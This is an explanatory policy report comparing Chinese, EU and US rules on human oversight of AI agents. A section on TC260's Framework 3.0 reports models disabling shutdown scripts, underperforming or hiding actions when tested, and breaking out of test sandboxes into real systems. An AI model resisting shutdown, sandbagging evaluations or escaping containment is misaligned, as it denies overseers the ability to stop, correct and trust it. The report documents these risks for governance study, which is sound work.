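# Human oversight of AI agents in Chinese standards and research, compared with EU and US requirements

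## AI agents, human oversight and the bodies that write the rules

An AI agent (智能体) is an AI system that plans and carries out tasks by using tools and acting on other systems. Human oversight means the arrangements that let people understand, approve, correct or stop what the agent does. China, the European Union and the United States all have rules or recommendations on human oversight, but in different kinds of text. The EU has a single statute. The US has voluntary guidance, instructions to federal agencies and a growing number of state laws. China has policies, standards and technical guides, most of which bind no company directly. Much of the Chinese material on agents is new. DigiChina's *Lexicon* (2025), a Stanford guide to the Chinese vocabulary of agentic AI, still described specific regulation as nascent in October 2025. Seven months later three Chinese authorities issued a national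 policy on agents, and by the end of 2026 China also had interconnection standards, a revised safety framework and rules for phones that come with an agent installed.

### From answering to acting

When a traveller asks a phone to find and pay for a train that reaches Shanghai by noon on Friday, a chatbot can answer with a list of trains, while an AI agent searches the timetable, picks a train, enters the traveller's identity number and pays with a stored card. Products in early trials already do part of this. *智能体加速落地，“数字员工”走进千行百业* (Zhou, Wang and Li, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, describes a Nubia phone with ByteDance's Doubao assistant. When the user asks for a car home at six, the assistant works out the time and destination, calls up a ride-hailing service and chooses the vehicle and route, without the user having to click through an app.

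China's cyberspace, planning and industry authorities issued the country's policy on agents, known in English as the Implementation Opinions, on 8 May 2026. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) gives the policy's definition of agents as "intelligent systems capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution". In the bilingual text from Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, the word "autonomous" (自主) applies to all five abilities. In the travel example, the agent perceives the request and the booking page, remembers the home address, decides on a train, interacts with the railway's website and executes the payment. A chatbot may manage the first few of these, but the important difference for a supervisor is that an agent also executes.

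Oversight of a chatbot is almost automatic, because a person reads the answer before deciding what to do. LLM Agents Survey's *Governance & Regulation*, an online review of the field, notes that agents make chains of consequential decisions, act on outside systems and hand subtasks to other agents before anyone looks at the result, whereas most existing AI rules were written for systems that return an output for a person to act on. A traveller can check a chatbot's answer about a train before buying a ticket, but an agent may already have bought the wrong one without a refund option. Someone therefore has to decide in advance which accounts the agent may use, how much it may spend and at which steps it must wait, and then needs a way to monitor the task and stop it partway through.

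Chinese regulators give much the same reason for treating agents separately. In the *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), published by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, an official of the agency attributed the risks of privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control to agents' high autonomy and high permissions. In the preface to the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, likewise links new risks to AI's move from "answering questions" to "executing tasks", and warns that dangers in cyberspace now spread into the physical world.

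Engineers and lawyers call a supervisor who approves each action before it happens a "human in the loop". For example, an agent buying a ticket fills the basket, then waits at the payment page for the traveller to confirm. A "human on the loop" watches and can step in. Here the agent buys the ticket without asking, but the traveller sees each step on the screen and can press a button to stop it. One agent can work under both arrangements, searching while the traveller watches and asking for approval before it pays.

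A person who must approve forty small steps will probably stop reading them. Watching works only if the person notices a problem in time and the action can still be undone. The choice between approval and watching also depends on how many actions the agent takes. Zhou, Wang and Li report that an agent at a factory of the telecoms company ZTE in Nanjing rearranges stock at night in a warehouse with more than 100,000 storage positions. It moves the parts needed for the next day's orders closer to the production line. The monthly picking distance fell from over 400 kilometres to 160. Nobody could approve every move the agent makes, and requiring approval would lose the saving in distance.

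Such cases are becoming more common. Zhou and colleagues cite survey data in which the share of Chinese companies using agents rose from 17.3% at the end of 2024 to 40.3% in the first half of 2026. The State Council (2025), China's cabinet, is encouraging adoption. Its August 2025 opinions on an "AI+" initiative set a goal of more than 70% adoption of new smart devices, agents and similar applications by 2027. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, a commentary with an English translation of the Implementation Opinions, sums up the resulting attitude as "deploy first, govern along the way". That seems fair, since the authorities responsible for keeping agents under control have also been instructed to spread their use.

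### The ladder of Chinese documents

Few official Chinese texts on agents are binding, though a reader used to EU law may assume they all are. A document's rank strongly affects what a company must do.

Laws passed by the National People's Congress and its standing committee rank highest and bind everyone. The laws on cybersecurity and personal information already apply to agents, but China has not passed a general AI law. The State Council's legislative plan for 2026 called for faster progress on AI legislation, according to the policy briefing *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*. Departmental rules (部门规章) rank below both the laws and the State Council's regulations. A ministry issues them within its field and can back them with penalties. The closest recent example is the interim measures on anthropomorphic AI services (chatbots that imitate a person), finalised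 in April 2026.

Policy opinions (意见), such as the Implementation Opinions, set tasks for government bodies and indicate what those bodies will want from industry, but a company cannot be fined simply for departing from one. Ministries also issue notices, which can matter a good deal when the ministry controls a permit. On 6 November 2026 the industry ministry published a notice on phones, tablets and wearables with preinstalled agents. Zhao (2026), in *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理*, reports that the ministry wants risk assessments and better testing when manufacturers apply for telecoms network access for these devices, and expert review before a manufacturer adds an agent to phones already in use. Phones need that access approval, so manufacturers can hardly treat the notice as advice.

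China's mandatory national standards carry the letters GB, and under the Standardization Law nobody may make, sell, import or provide products or services that fall short of them. In July 2026 the Standardization Administration of China approved a project to write one on basic security requirements for agent applications, with the Cyberspace Administration in charge. It covers agents offered to the public. Yi (2026), in *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项*, calls it the world's first mandatory national standard on agent security and says it will give regulators a legal basis for supervision, market access and testing. Parts of the article read like an advertisement for China Mobile, the state-owned operator that leads the drafting. SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026*, a report from the European standards bodies' expert office in China, records complaints that the technology is immature, that early binding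 rules could hold back innovation, and that the definition of an agent remains unclear. The last complaint looks the hardest to answer. A phrase like "autonomous perception, memory, decision-making" is workable in a policy, but a phone maker has to be able to tell from a mandatory standard whether its voice assistant is covered.

Recommended national standards are labelled GB/T. The state encourages companies to use them, and a company that publicly declares that it follows one must do so. GB/Z, a separate category, covers guidance documents, usually for technology that is still changing. The seven standards of June 2026 on connecting agents to one another are in this category, and *智能体互联网从概念走向落地，首套国家级标准体系出炉* (Zhu, 2026) gives their number as GB/Z 185-2026. Officials and the press correctly call them national standards, but they have less weight than the name suggests.

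TC260's secretariat also issues practice guides (实践指南), which are short, non-binding technical documents. The committee itself publishes the AI Safety Governance Framework, a catalogue of risks and countermeasures now in its third version. Industry pledges rank below these texts. In November 2026, twenty organisations, including Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba and a government research academy, launched a self-discipline pact on agents at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, according to Science and Technology Daily's *智能体安全互联有了自律公约* (2026). The pact relies on the signatories' own promise, although the Implementation Opinions encourage such pacts.

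Ignoring the voluntary texts still carries risk because they can become requirements in practice, as the example of internet-connected cameras shows. The Cyberspace Administration proposed a cybersecurity label for consumer devices in late 2025. In March 2026 TC260's secretariat published a draft practice guide on cameras, which SESEC reports is the basis for testing under the scheme. Within weeks, a working group was discussing a national standard built on the guide. A manufacturer that wanted the label therefore had to take account of a document with no legal force. The framework has a looser link to enforcement. Wen Yuheng, an AI law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that version 3.0 is not mandatory but serves as a benchmark, and that regulators may follow it when they oversee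 AI products. This is one scholar's expectation, and the camera case is better evidence because the guide's link to testing is documented.

### TC260 and its drafters

TC260 is short for National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity. It belongs to the Standardization Administration, but the Cyberspace Administration strongly influences its work. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that the committee prepared the latest AI safety governance framework under the Cyberspace Administration's guidance, and that the drafters included the agency's data and technology centre and the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies. The committee's secretariat is at the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), a research institute under the industry ministry. By April 2026 the committee had published more than 400 national standards on cybersecurity and data security and was preparing over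 80 more.

TC260 has had a separate working group on AI, WG9, only since its meetings in Zhuhai from 31 March to 3 April 2026. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, chairs it. SESEC counts 89 member organisations, including the Chinese subsidiaries of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Dell and Siemens. Membership alone does not show how much influence these foreign companies have on drafts. WG9 shares the subject with the working group on data security, WG8, which has taken up a proposed standard on how agents process data.

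Most drafters come from state institutes and large companies. The lead drafters of the mandatory agent standard are China Mobile, CESI and the national computer emergency response centre. Private companies such as Huawei and Alibaba have long taken part in TC260's drafting groups. A different committee, the AI subcommittee of the national committee on information technology, handled the seven interconnection standards. According to Zhou (2026) in *工业和信息化部：依托标准牵引智能体技术创新*, more than 70 companies, universities and institutes supplied drafters for them. CESI also speaks for that work, so it helps write both the rules for connecting agents and the rules for securing them.

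A national standard starts as a proposal in a working group. Once the Standardization Administration approves the project, the drafters prepare a text, release it for public comment, normally for at least 60 days, then revise it and send it for review and approval. The agent standard was proposed in the spring and approved as a project in July. WG9 held its third full meeting of the year on 18 July, and *重磅！六大领域 AI 安全标准即将公开征求意见*, a news digest (每日新闻摘录, 2026), reported that AI security standards for six fields were about to go out for comment. WG9's leaders do not expect approval of the mandatory standard on anthropomorphic services until April 2027, a year after the rule it supports. Practice guides go through fewer steps, since the secretariat can consult on a draft and issue the result itself.

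### The EU and the US

The EU began with a regulation, the AI Act of 2024, which applies directly in every member state and sets duties for "high-risk" AI systems, including human oversight. The Act states these duties in general terms and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC draft at the European Commission's request. A company may ignore these standards and prove compliance in another way. If it follows a standard that the Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that its system meets the duties that the standard covers. A company can therefore look up the legal effect of a voluntary European standard in advance, whereas in China the effect of a voluntary text depends much more on what a regulator later does with it.

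The US has no general federal statute on AI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. The White House budget office sets binding requirements for federal agencies, with stricter ones for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects. States including California and New York pass their own laws for private developers. Where rules are voluntary, outsiders depend on what companies choose to disclose. LLM Agents Survey reports that the 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 leading agents, found that most developers share little information on safety and evaluations.

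### Chinese documents, 2024 to 2026

China produces many AI standards. *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), issued by the industry ministry (MIIT) and three other bodies, called for more than 50 new national and industry standards on AI by 2026 and already listed agents as a key technology. By August 2026 the ministry counted nearly 200 key AI standards, according to Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026). The table covers only the documents that matter most for the oversight of agents.

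| Date | Document | Issuer | Legal force | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Guidelines for the AI standards system | Industry ministry and three other bodies | Policy; directs standards work | Plan for AI standards, with agents as a key technology |
| September 2024 | AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0 | TC260 | Voluntary | Risks of AI technology and its use |
| August 2025 | "AI+" Opinions | State Council | Policy; directs government bodies | Adoption of AI across the economy |
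| September 2025 | AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | TC260 | Voluntary | Adds wider social risks and principles for trustworthy AI |
| April 2026 | Interim measures on anthropomorphic AI services | Cyberspace Administration (lead drafter) | Binding departmental rule | Chatbots that imitate people |
| 8 May 2026 | Implementation Opinions on agents | Cyberspace, planning and industry authorities | Policy; directs government bodies | Development, security and 19 uses of agents |
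| June 2026 | Seven interconnection standards, GB/Z 185-2026 | Standardization Administration | Guidance | Identity, discovery, interaction and tool use |
| July 2026 | Project for a GB standard on agent security | Standardization Administration | None yet; mandatory once in force | Minimum security for agents offered to the public |
| 14 September 2026 | AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | TC260 | Voluntary | Adds a risk management framework for agents |
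| 6 November 2026 | Notice on devices with preinstalled agents | Industry ministry | Administrative notice, tied to network access | Testing, risk assessment and upgrades |
| November 2026 | Self-discipline pact on agents | Twenty companies and institutes | Signatories' own promise | Trust and interconnection between agents |

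## What Chinese frameworks mean by keeping AI under human control

For five years, Chinese official texts have included nearly the same sentence, that AI must always remain under human control (确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下). It appears in a set of ethical norms, a diplomatic initiative and two versions of TC260's safety framework, but it doesn't specify who should have control. In the ethical norms it is anyone who deals with an AI system, while elsewhere it can be a company or the state. A phone maker has to know who is meant, because a stop button, a testing laboratory and a domestic supply of chips can all count as ways of keeping AI under control.

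### From a personal right to a developer's duty

In September 2021 an expert committee under the science ministry issued the Ethical Norms for New Generation AI (新一代人工智能伦理规范), which are among the oldest of the Chinese texts and the most generous to individuals. Under the norm on controllability, people should have full power to decide for themselves. They may choose whether to accept a service that AI provides, withdraw from an interaction with AI at any time, and halt an AI system's operation at any time. The Chinese verb for "halt", 中止, means to break off something under way and is weaker than "terminate", which some English versions use. Withdrawing from an interaction with an agent does not necessarily halt the agent. If a traveller closes the chat window, the agent may still complete a purchase unless the traveller can also halt the agent.

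The Norms are ethical guidance and carry no penalties. They also give people who do not operate the system, such as a job applicant screened by an employer's agent, no way to use the right to halt it. Even so, they went further than the principles the same national AI governance committee had issued two years earlier. *新一代人工智能治理原则* (2019) listed "secure and controllable" among eight principles, but as a quality that engineers should improve, along with transparency and reliability.

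The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping proposed in October 2023, moved the duty to developers. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (2024), in *人工智能风险治理报告*, cites the initiative's call for safer, more reliable, more controllable and fairer AI. The initiative repeats the sentence on human control in a passage about what research and development organisations should do. This is compatible with the 2021 Norms, since people can halt a system only if its developer built a way to do so. But a duty on developers in general doesn't give the traveller anything specific to demand.

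### Three versions of the framework

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) has four principles, which cover tolerance for innovation, agile governance, combining technology with management, and international cooperation. None concerns human control. The framework lists loss of control last among its risks, as an ethical risk for the future in which AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from humans. The technical measures against ethical risks hardly address this and mostly deal with discrimination and emergency controls in key sectors.

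The safety guidelines in version 1.0 cover everyday control, and their recommendations depend on the user. Government departments, operators of critical infrastructure and others whose work affects public safety should make sure that AI operates under human authorisation. They should record when staff reject an AI decision, and be able to switch quickly to manual methods after an accident. The guidelines advise general users to choose reputable suppliers, read the contract and be careful with personal information. They do not tell general users how to halt or overrule an AI system, or mention doing so, although the 2021 Norms had promised everyone that right.

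TC260 added a fifth principle in 2025, "trustworthy application and preventing loss of control". *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (CISS, 2025), a bilingual study from a security research centre at Tsinghua University, reproduces the wording. The principle calls for strict prevention of loss-of-control risks that could threaten humanity's survival and development, and ends with the familiar sentence on human control. TC260 also revised its 2024 scenario, in which AI might now make a sudden, unexpected leap in intelligence before it acquires resources and competes with humans for control. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) reports that Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory called the new version a "major leap" because its core aim had moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control.

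An appendix on trustworthy AI made the principle somewhat more concrete. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, note that it lists human control first. A human control system at critical stages should ensure that people "retain the final decision-making authority". TC260 suggested circuit breakers and one-click controls for extreme situations.

At the end of 2025, Tsinghua CISS found no established definition of AI "loss of control" (失控) in the Chinese literature. Li Qiang, the military law scholar who wrote the CISS entry, proposed that control is lost when an AI system fails to operate according to human-intended objectives, or when humans cannot effectively oversee it and intervene. The first condition seems too broad. An agent that books the wrong train has missed its user's objective, but if the user can cancel the ticket at once, most people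 would call this a mistake rather than a loss of control.

Li borrows a more useful distinction from international law. To decide whether a state is responsible for an armed group's acts, courts ask how far the state controlled the group. "Effective control" requires direct orders for the particular act, while "overall control" requires organising, coordinating or planning the group's actions. By analogy, a traveller who confirms a payment has effective control over it, while one who sets only a destination and a budget has overall control at most.

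Framework 2.0 used the same Chinese word for another danger, that extremists could learn from AI how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. In that case, governments lose control of knowledge they want to contain, even though the AI system may be doing exactly what its user asks.

Principle 1.5 of Framework 3.0 keeps the 2025 version's heading and closing sentence on human control, but the text between them is new. TC260 replaced the reference to humanity's survival with a more immediate problem, agents whose behaviour goes out of control (智能体行为失控). It then says China should establish laws and regulations, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. Human survival now appears in principle 1.1, among the interests that call for prompt action when endangered.

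TC260 also remains worried about the long term. In the preface, it states that AI already shows a self-accelerating trend, with models that optimise and recursively improve themselves, and that the speed and direction of progress might exceed human foresight and control. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes Chinese policymakers as largely seeing AI as powerful but governable, which is a more confident view than TC260 takes in the preface.

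| | Framework 1.0 (2024) | Framework 2.0 (2025) | Framework 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle on human control | None | Prevent loss of control that threatens human survival | Prevent loss of control, with agents' behaviour as a prominent risk |
| AI escaping human control | Ethical risk for the future | Possible after a sudden leap in intelligence | Possible in future; related behaviour already reported in models |
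| Principles for trustworthy AI | None | Appendix, with final human decisions first | Appendix 3 |
| Grading | Concept of grading AI systems | Five levels of risk | Grading principles in Appendix 1 |

### Agents and unexpected behaviour in Framework 3.0

TC260 now puts agents first among the risks of applying AI. In 2024 it put information and content first. The agent category has four parts, and the train booking from the previous section can illustrate each.

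Identity and permission risks arise when someone steals the agent's credentials or the user grants it too much access, so that it opens accounts it should not. Reasoning and planning risks arise when the agent misreads the request, strays from the task or has its goal changed by an outsider. For example, it might take "by noon on Friday" to mean a departure at noon. Tool-calling risks come from the services the agent relies on, such as a tampered timetable plug-in that returns false trains. Memory risks affect the information the agent stores. For example, an identity number can leak, or an attacker can alter a home address.

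One safeguard will not cover all four. A confirmation screen before payment gives the traveller a good chance of noticing a booking for the wrong train. But it can't protect an identity number that has already leaked, and it may mislead the traveller if its details came from the same false timetable. Appendix 2 therefore sets out a separate risk management framework for agents.

Under cybersecurity, TC260 also describes the danger of an agent with a legitimate task breaking the rules and attacking other computer systems on its own. Screening users for bad intentions would miss this danger, because no hostile person has to give the order.

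The passage most relevant to human control is a box on unexpected autonomous behaviour, which TC260 places with the defects of models themselves. Citing industry reports, TC260 describes models that were told by a user to shut down but changed or disabled the shutdown script to keep working. It also describes models that detected they were being evaluated and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done, and others that broke out of isolated test environments and intruded into real systems to raise their test scores. The list of model risks in version 1.0 covered flaws such as bias, unreliable output and vulnerability to attack, but nothing comparable to these behaviours.

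The box names no company or model. The Straits Times reported in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) that escaped OpenAI agents intruded into the model repository Hugging Face in July 2026, two months before the box was published. Chinese models have behaved similarly. In August, Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot, bypassed a testing sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, argues from such incidents that Chinese and American companies and researchers need direct channels for sharing safety information.

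TC260 raises three concerns based on these cases. Operational control (操作可控性) is in doubt if a model takes permissions or resources that nobody gave it. Interruptibility (可中断性) fails if a model can get around a command to stop, and a visible stop button would then be worse than none because people would rely on it. The validity of safety tests (安全评测有效性) is reduced if a model behaves differently once it detects that it is being tested.

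Of these, the concern about tests is the most awkward for Chinese regulators, because so much of their system depends on testing. In an interview with the state broadcaster CCTV, Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a combination of company self-assessment, third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. All three can reach the same wrong result if the model hides its abilities each time. Li also mentioned tests that change with the technology and the setting of use, which should help, but a model might still recognise that it is being tested.

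Framework 3.0 ends with Appendix 3, the fundamental principles for trustworthy AI, a title that TC260 first used in the 2025 version. The 2025 version required final human authority at "critical stages", which a company would first have to identify. That question hardly arises for a chatbot, but it determines most of the design of an agent that takes forty steps to book a journey. The appendix is therefore best read as a statement of aims that have to be put into practice through the grading rules and the agent framework in the other two appendices.

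### A user's control, a company's and the state's

Chinese texts use "controllable" (可控) in at least three senses. One is user control, which means that a person can direct, overrule and stop an AI system. The 2021 Norms use the word in this sense, as does the May 2026 policy on agents, under which users keep the final decision. The box in version 3.0 also fits this sense, since its first example is a model that disobeys a user.

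Company control means a developer or provider can detect faults in its product, correct them and withdraw the product if necessary. CCTV reports that under Framework 3.0, companies should build safety requirements into design, development, launch, operation and withdrawal. Wang Zhiwei, of the Cyberspace Administration's data and technology centre, admitted in the same broadcast that there was still no regular professional testing for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components or weak guardrails.

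State control concerns security in a broader sense, which covers what AI tells the public and whether China can get the technology. "Secure and controllable" (安全可控) was a slogan of Chinese technology policy long before chatbots. In 2014 the banking regulator told banks to use more secure and controllable information technology, which foreign suppliers understood as a preference for Chinese products. TC260 includes the phrase in the guiding principles of version 3.0. It also warns, as it did in 2024, that certain countries use export controls to cut off chips, software and tools. In version 1.0, it listed "ideological security" among the interests that AI-generated content could endanger.

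*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) uses "control" only for operational action before or during an event, and "oversight" for action afterwards or at the level of policy and governance. A traveller who stops a payment exercises control, while a regulator who inspects a company's test reports exercises oversight. Chinese texts describe both as keeping AI controllable, so a provider could satisfy the regulator with good records and still leave the traveller unable to stop anything.

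An AI system can also be under human control in one sense but not another. An American model with an excellent stop button would satisfy a user but not an official worried about export controls. An agent built on Chinese chips with thorough content filters could reassure the official even if its user couldn't interrupt it.

### The criticism that state control comes first

Critics can argue that state control of AI has displaced user control. The strongest evidence is Sheehan and Singer's finding that control over politically sensitive content has been the core driver of China's binding AI rules, while concerns such as privacy and discrimination have played a supplementary role. The binding 2023 interim measures on generative AI require providers to uphold "core socialist values", whereas the right to halt an AI system comes from ethical norms that carry no penalties. Sheehan and Singer also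 observe that, for the Communist Party, losing human control of AI means losing party control of it.

Protections for individuals may also be weaker in practice than on paper. The national standard *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence* adds safeguards for personal information and copyright in training data. CSET's translators doubt, in a note to their translation, that the stricter measures are enforceable, given the fierce competition and rapid releases in China's AI industry.

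The best reply in the Chinese texts is that the user and the state now need the same thing. A model that disables its own shutdown script prevents its user from shutting it down, and if it runs in a power company, it also threatens national security. In Jiang's article, Wang Yingchun similarly treats national security, social stability and humanity's survival as a single bottom line.

Changes between the versions support this reply to some extent. The opening of version 1.0 included a commitment to safeguard "national sovereignty, security and development interests", but the corresponding passage of version 3.0 does not. Principle 1.1 used to list national security first among the interests to be protected. It now lists the lawful rights and interests of the public first, although the order may simply run from smaller interests to larger ones. TC260 also criticises closed models because the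 vendor alone designs their safety mechanisms and users cannot adjust them. This criticism serves China's interest in open models, many of which are Chinese, but it is also made on behalf of users.

The reply works for accidents, where everyone wants the agent to stop, but not for cases where the user and the state want different things. If a user asks an agent to collect articles on a banned political subject and the agent refuses, the state would consider the agent under control, but the user would have a tool that ignores instructions. Developers everywhere make models refuse some requests, such as help with weapons, so refusal alone proves little. But the five principles of version 3.0 do not rank the user's authority against the state's, and China's binding rules have so far been clearer about the state's. The mandatory standard on agent security will be a better test of the criticism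 than any framework, because its drafters can legally require that users be able to stop an agent.

### Purposes in EU and US texts

The EU AI Act gives human oversight a narrower purpose. Article 14(1) requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under Article 14(2), the aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights from intended use or reasonably foreseeable misuse, particularly where such risks remain despite the Act's other requirements. This aim does not include protecting state security or supply chains, and the Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

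Article 14 also differs from Chinese user control in whom it protects. The person overseeing a recruitment system works for the employer, but the rights at stake are mostly the applicants'. Giving the employer's staff the final decision is only a means of protecting applicants, and it fails if staff approve every rejection without reviewing it. The 2021 Norms and the May policy focus on the person who deals with the AI system directly. That focus suits an AI agent that books travel on a user's phone better than software that makes decisions about other people.

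Besides protecting people, the EU wants companies to use AI. *Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, lists the functioning of the internal market and the uptake of trustworthy AI among its objectives, together with health, safety and fundamental rights. However, Article 14 does not make wider use of AI a purpose of oversight.

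US federal documents link oversight to adoption much more closely. The White House budget office's 2025 memorandum to agencies, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, treats safeguards as a way to earn the trust that faster use requires. NIST's initiative on agent standards, begun in February 2026, likewise aims for agents that people adopt with confidence and that act securely on their users' behalf. In the memorandum, rights and safety help determine which uses count as high-impact, and agencies must provide human oversight for those uses. Chinese policy similarly combines promoting agents with keeping them controllable, but the American documents give agencies no general duty to keep AI under human control.

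## Which agents must have a human overseer

Under the EU AI Act, whether the buyer of an AI agent must appoint a human overseer depends mainly on the purpose for which the provider sells the agent. For US federal agencies, it depends on what the agent's output will decide, and most American companies face no such test. Chinese policy divides agents into two tiers by sector. The tiers determine how closely the authorities check an agent, but neither requires a human overseer.

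### The two tiers in the Implementation Opinions

Item 11 of the Implementation Opinions, as translated by Geopolitechs, sets the stricter tier for "sensitive sectors and key industries". In these sectors, the Cyberspace Administration and the sector's regulator jointly decide where companies may use agents. They can require a company to file its agent (register the product's details with the authorities) and have it tested. They can also order recalls, which for software would presumably mean a forced update or withdrawal from service.

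Entertainment and office work are the policy's examples of lower-risk fields. Companies in these fields assess their own compliance and report information to the authorities. Platforms police the agents they carry, and industry bodies write rules for their members.

The Opinions do not list sensitive sectors. The best indication is item 3, which supports mandatory standards for healthcare, transport, media and public security. Geopolitechs also expects strict treatment for finance, energy, the courts and government services. Media differs from the other sectors in item 3 because AI agents used for news rarely put anyone in physical danger, but its inclusion fits the concern with public information behind China's binding AI rules.

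Under item 6, users keep the final say over an agent's autonomous actions in both tiers. Chinese policymakers therefore expect some human authority over shopping agents as well as medical ones. But a user who can overrule an agent is a weaker safeguard than an overseer whose job is to watch it, because the user may be busy, untrained or asleep.

Local governments have barely started on tiered supervision. Beijing's measures on agents, issued by early September 2026, only commit the city to exploring it, according to Science and Technology Daily's *十条举措让智能体更“能干”* (2026). Filing is well established under older rules on generative AI. By October the city had completed filings for 259 large models, and the phone assistants from Xiaomi, Samsung and Doubao had also been filed.

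### Whether the Implementation Opinions bind companies

The opinions do not bind companies directly. Like other policy opinions, they assign tasks to government bodies, and the official text has no effective date or penalties. The verbs used for companies are usually "encourage" and "guide". Even filing, testing and recall must follow existing laws, regulations, regulatory requirements and security standards, so a regulator needs a separate legal basis to force a hospital to file its agent.

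Unlike the Opinions, the interim measures on anthropomorphic AI services bind companies. They took effect on 15 July 2026, and some commentators mistakenly call the Opinions enforceable from that date. The two are easy to confuse because the Cyberspace Administration led the work on both, they came out about a month apart, and both address emotional dependence on AI.

Wang Xinrui, a lawyer at Shihui Partners, also reads the Opinions as a supporting document for the State Council's "AI+" policy. In the briefing *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, Wang says they are aimed at governments, public institutions, state-owned enterprises and major platform companies, and suggests that "small-incision" laws on typical risks can follow. A public hospital or a state-owned bank answers to the bodies that received these tasks, so it will probably treat the Opinions as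 instructions, even though a private software company could lawfully disregard them.

### Grading by scenario, intelligence and scale

An agent's sector is a rough guide to how dangerous it is. An office agent with permission to delete a company's files can do more damage than a hospital agent that gives directions to the car park. TC260's Framework 3.0 uses a finer method. Its principle 1.2 calls for grading risks by application scenario, level of intelligence and scale of use, then matching measures to the grade. Appendix 1 covers the grading principles.

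The scenario is the setting in which people use the system. The level of intelligence is what the system can do, including how much it does on its own. Scale matters because a flaw repeats across users. A booking agent that misreads dates would inconvenience a single traveller, but it could leave whole trains half empty if it ran on fifty million phones.

The 2025 version used the same three dimensions. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists that version's five risk levels as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. A draft national standard would turn the idea into a method companies can apply. TC260's secretariat released the draft on 15 July 2026, which may have added to the confusion over that date.

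The draft standard also has five levels, according to China Briefing, a business publication from the consultancy Dezan Shira. Developers and operators first classify an application by its scenario, task and capabilities. Tasks range from generating content to supporting decisions and controlling something autonomously. They then assess how likely and how severe each risk is, and the strictest applicable level becomes the overall grade. A harmless setting therefore could not lower the grade of an application rated high for autonomous control, so the office agent that deletes files should still receive a high grade.

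China Briefing gives the deadline for comments as 13 September 2027 and calls the consultation unusually long. The year may be an error, since 13 September 2026 is exactly 60 days after the release, the normal minimum. Standards of this type are usually recommended (GB/T), and a high grade does not by itself oblige a company to appoint an overseer. China Briefing expects regulators to attach heavier filing, assessment or licensing duties to the higher grades, and advises companies to plan their human oversight around the level they hope to reach. Its publisher sells compliance advice, but the expectation is reasonable because voluntary Chinese texts have gained force before.

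### The EU's high-risk categories

The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. AI that is a safety component of a regulated product such as a lift, or is itself a regulated product such as a medical device, is high-risk if product safety law requires an independent body to assess the product's conformity. A system can also be high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, education, essential services, critical infrastructure and law enforcement.

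A provider can exempt a system from Annex III by showing that the system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for someone else's assessment. Systems that profile people never qualify for this exemption.

Annex III does not mention agents, and whether one is high-risk depends on its "intended purpose", which the provider defines in its instructions, advertising and technical documentation. A general-purpose agent that books trains, writes code and summarises CVs is high-risk if the provider markets it for screening job applicants, but not merely because somebody could use it to reject them.

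If an employer uses a general-purpose agent for recruitment without the provider's involvement, Article 25 treats the employer as the provider of a high-risk system, who must design it for effective oversight. An employer who rents the agent from a large AI company can hardly redesign it, and would do better to buy a product made for recruitment or not use the agent on job applications at all.

The EU has also postponed these duties, which include the Act's best-known rule on human oversight. The 2026 amendments, part of a package known as the Digital Omnibus, moved the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The rule will mostly not apply to systems already on the market by those dates unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Developers update agents so often that many may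 lose this exemption, although the Act does not fully settle which changes are significant.

The EU's Annex III lists high-risk systems by use, so autonomy alone does not put an agent on the list. For now, a highly autonomous agent can fall outside the high-risk category while a simple program that ranks job applicants falls inside it. When the European Commission proposes adding uses to Annex III, it must consider how autonomously a system acts and whether a person can override it. TC260's method handles autonomy better in principle, because a system's level of intelligence directly affects its grade, but only the EU's list will be backed by fines.

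### Federal agencies and frontier developers in the US

For US federal agencies, the White House budget office's April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, defines AI as "high-impact" if it has legal, material, binding or significant effects on matters such as civil rights, access to housing or credit, health and safety, and critical infrastructure. The memorandum also lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including the diagnosis and treatment of patients.

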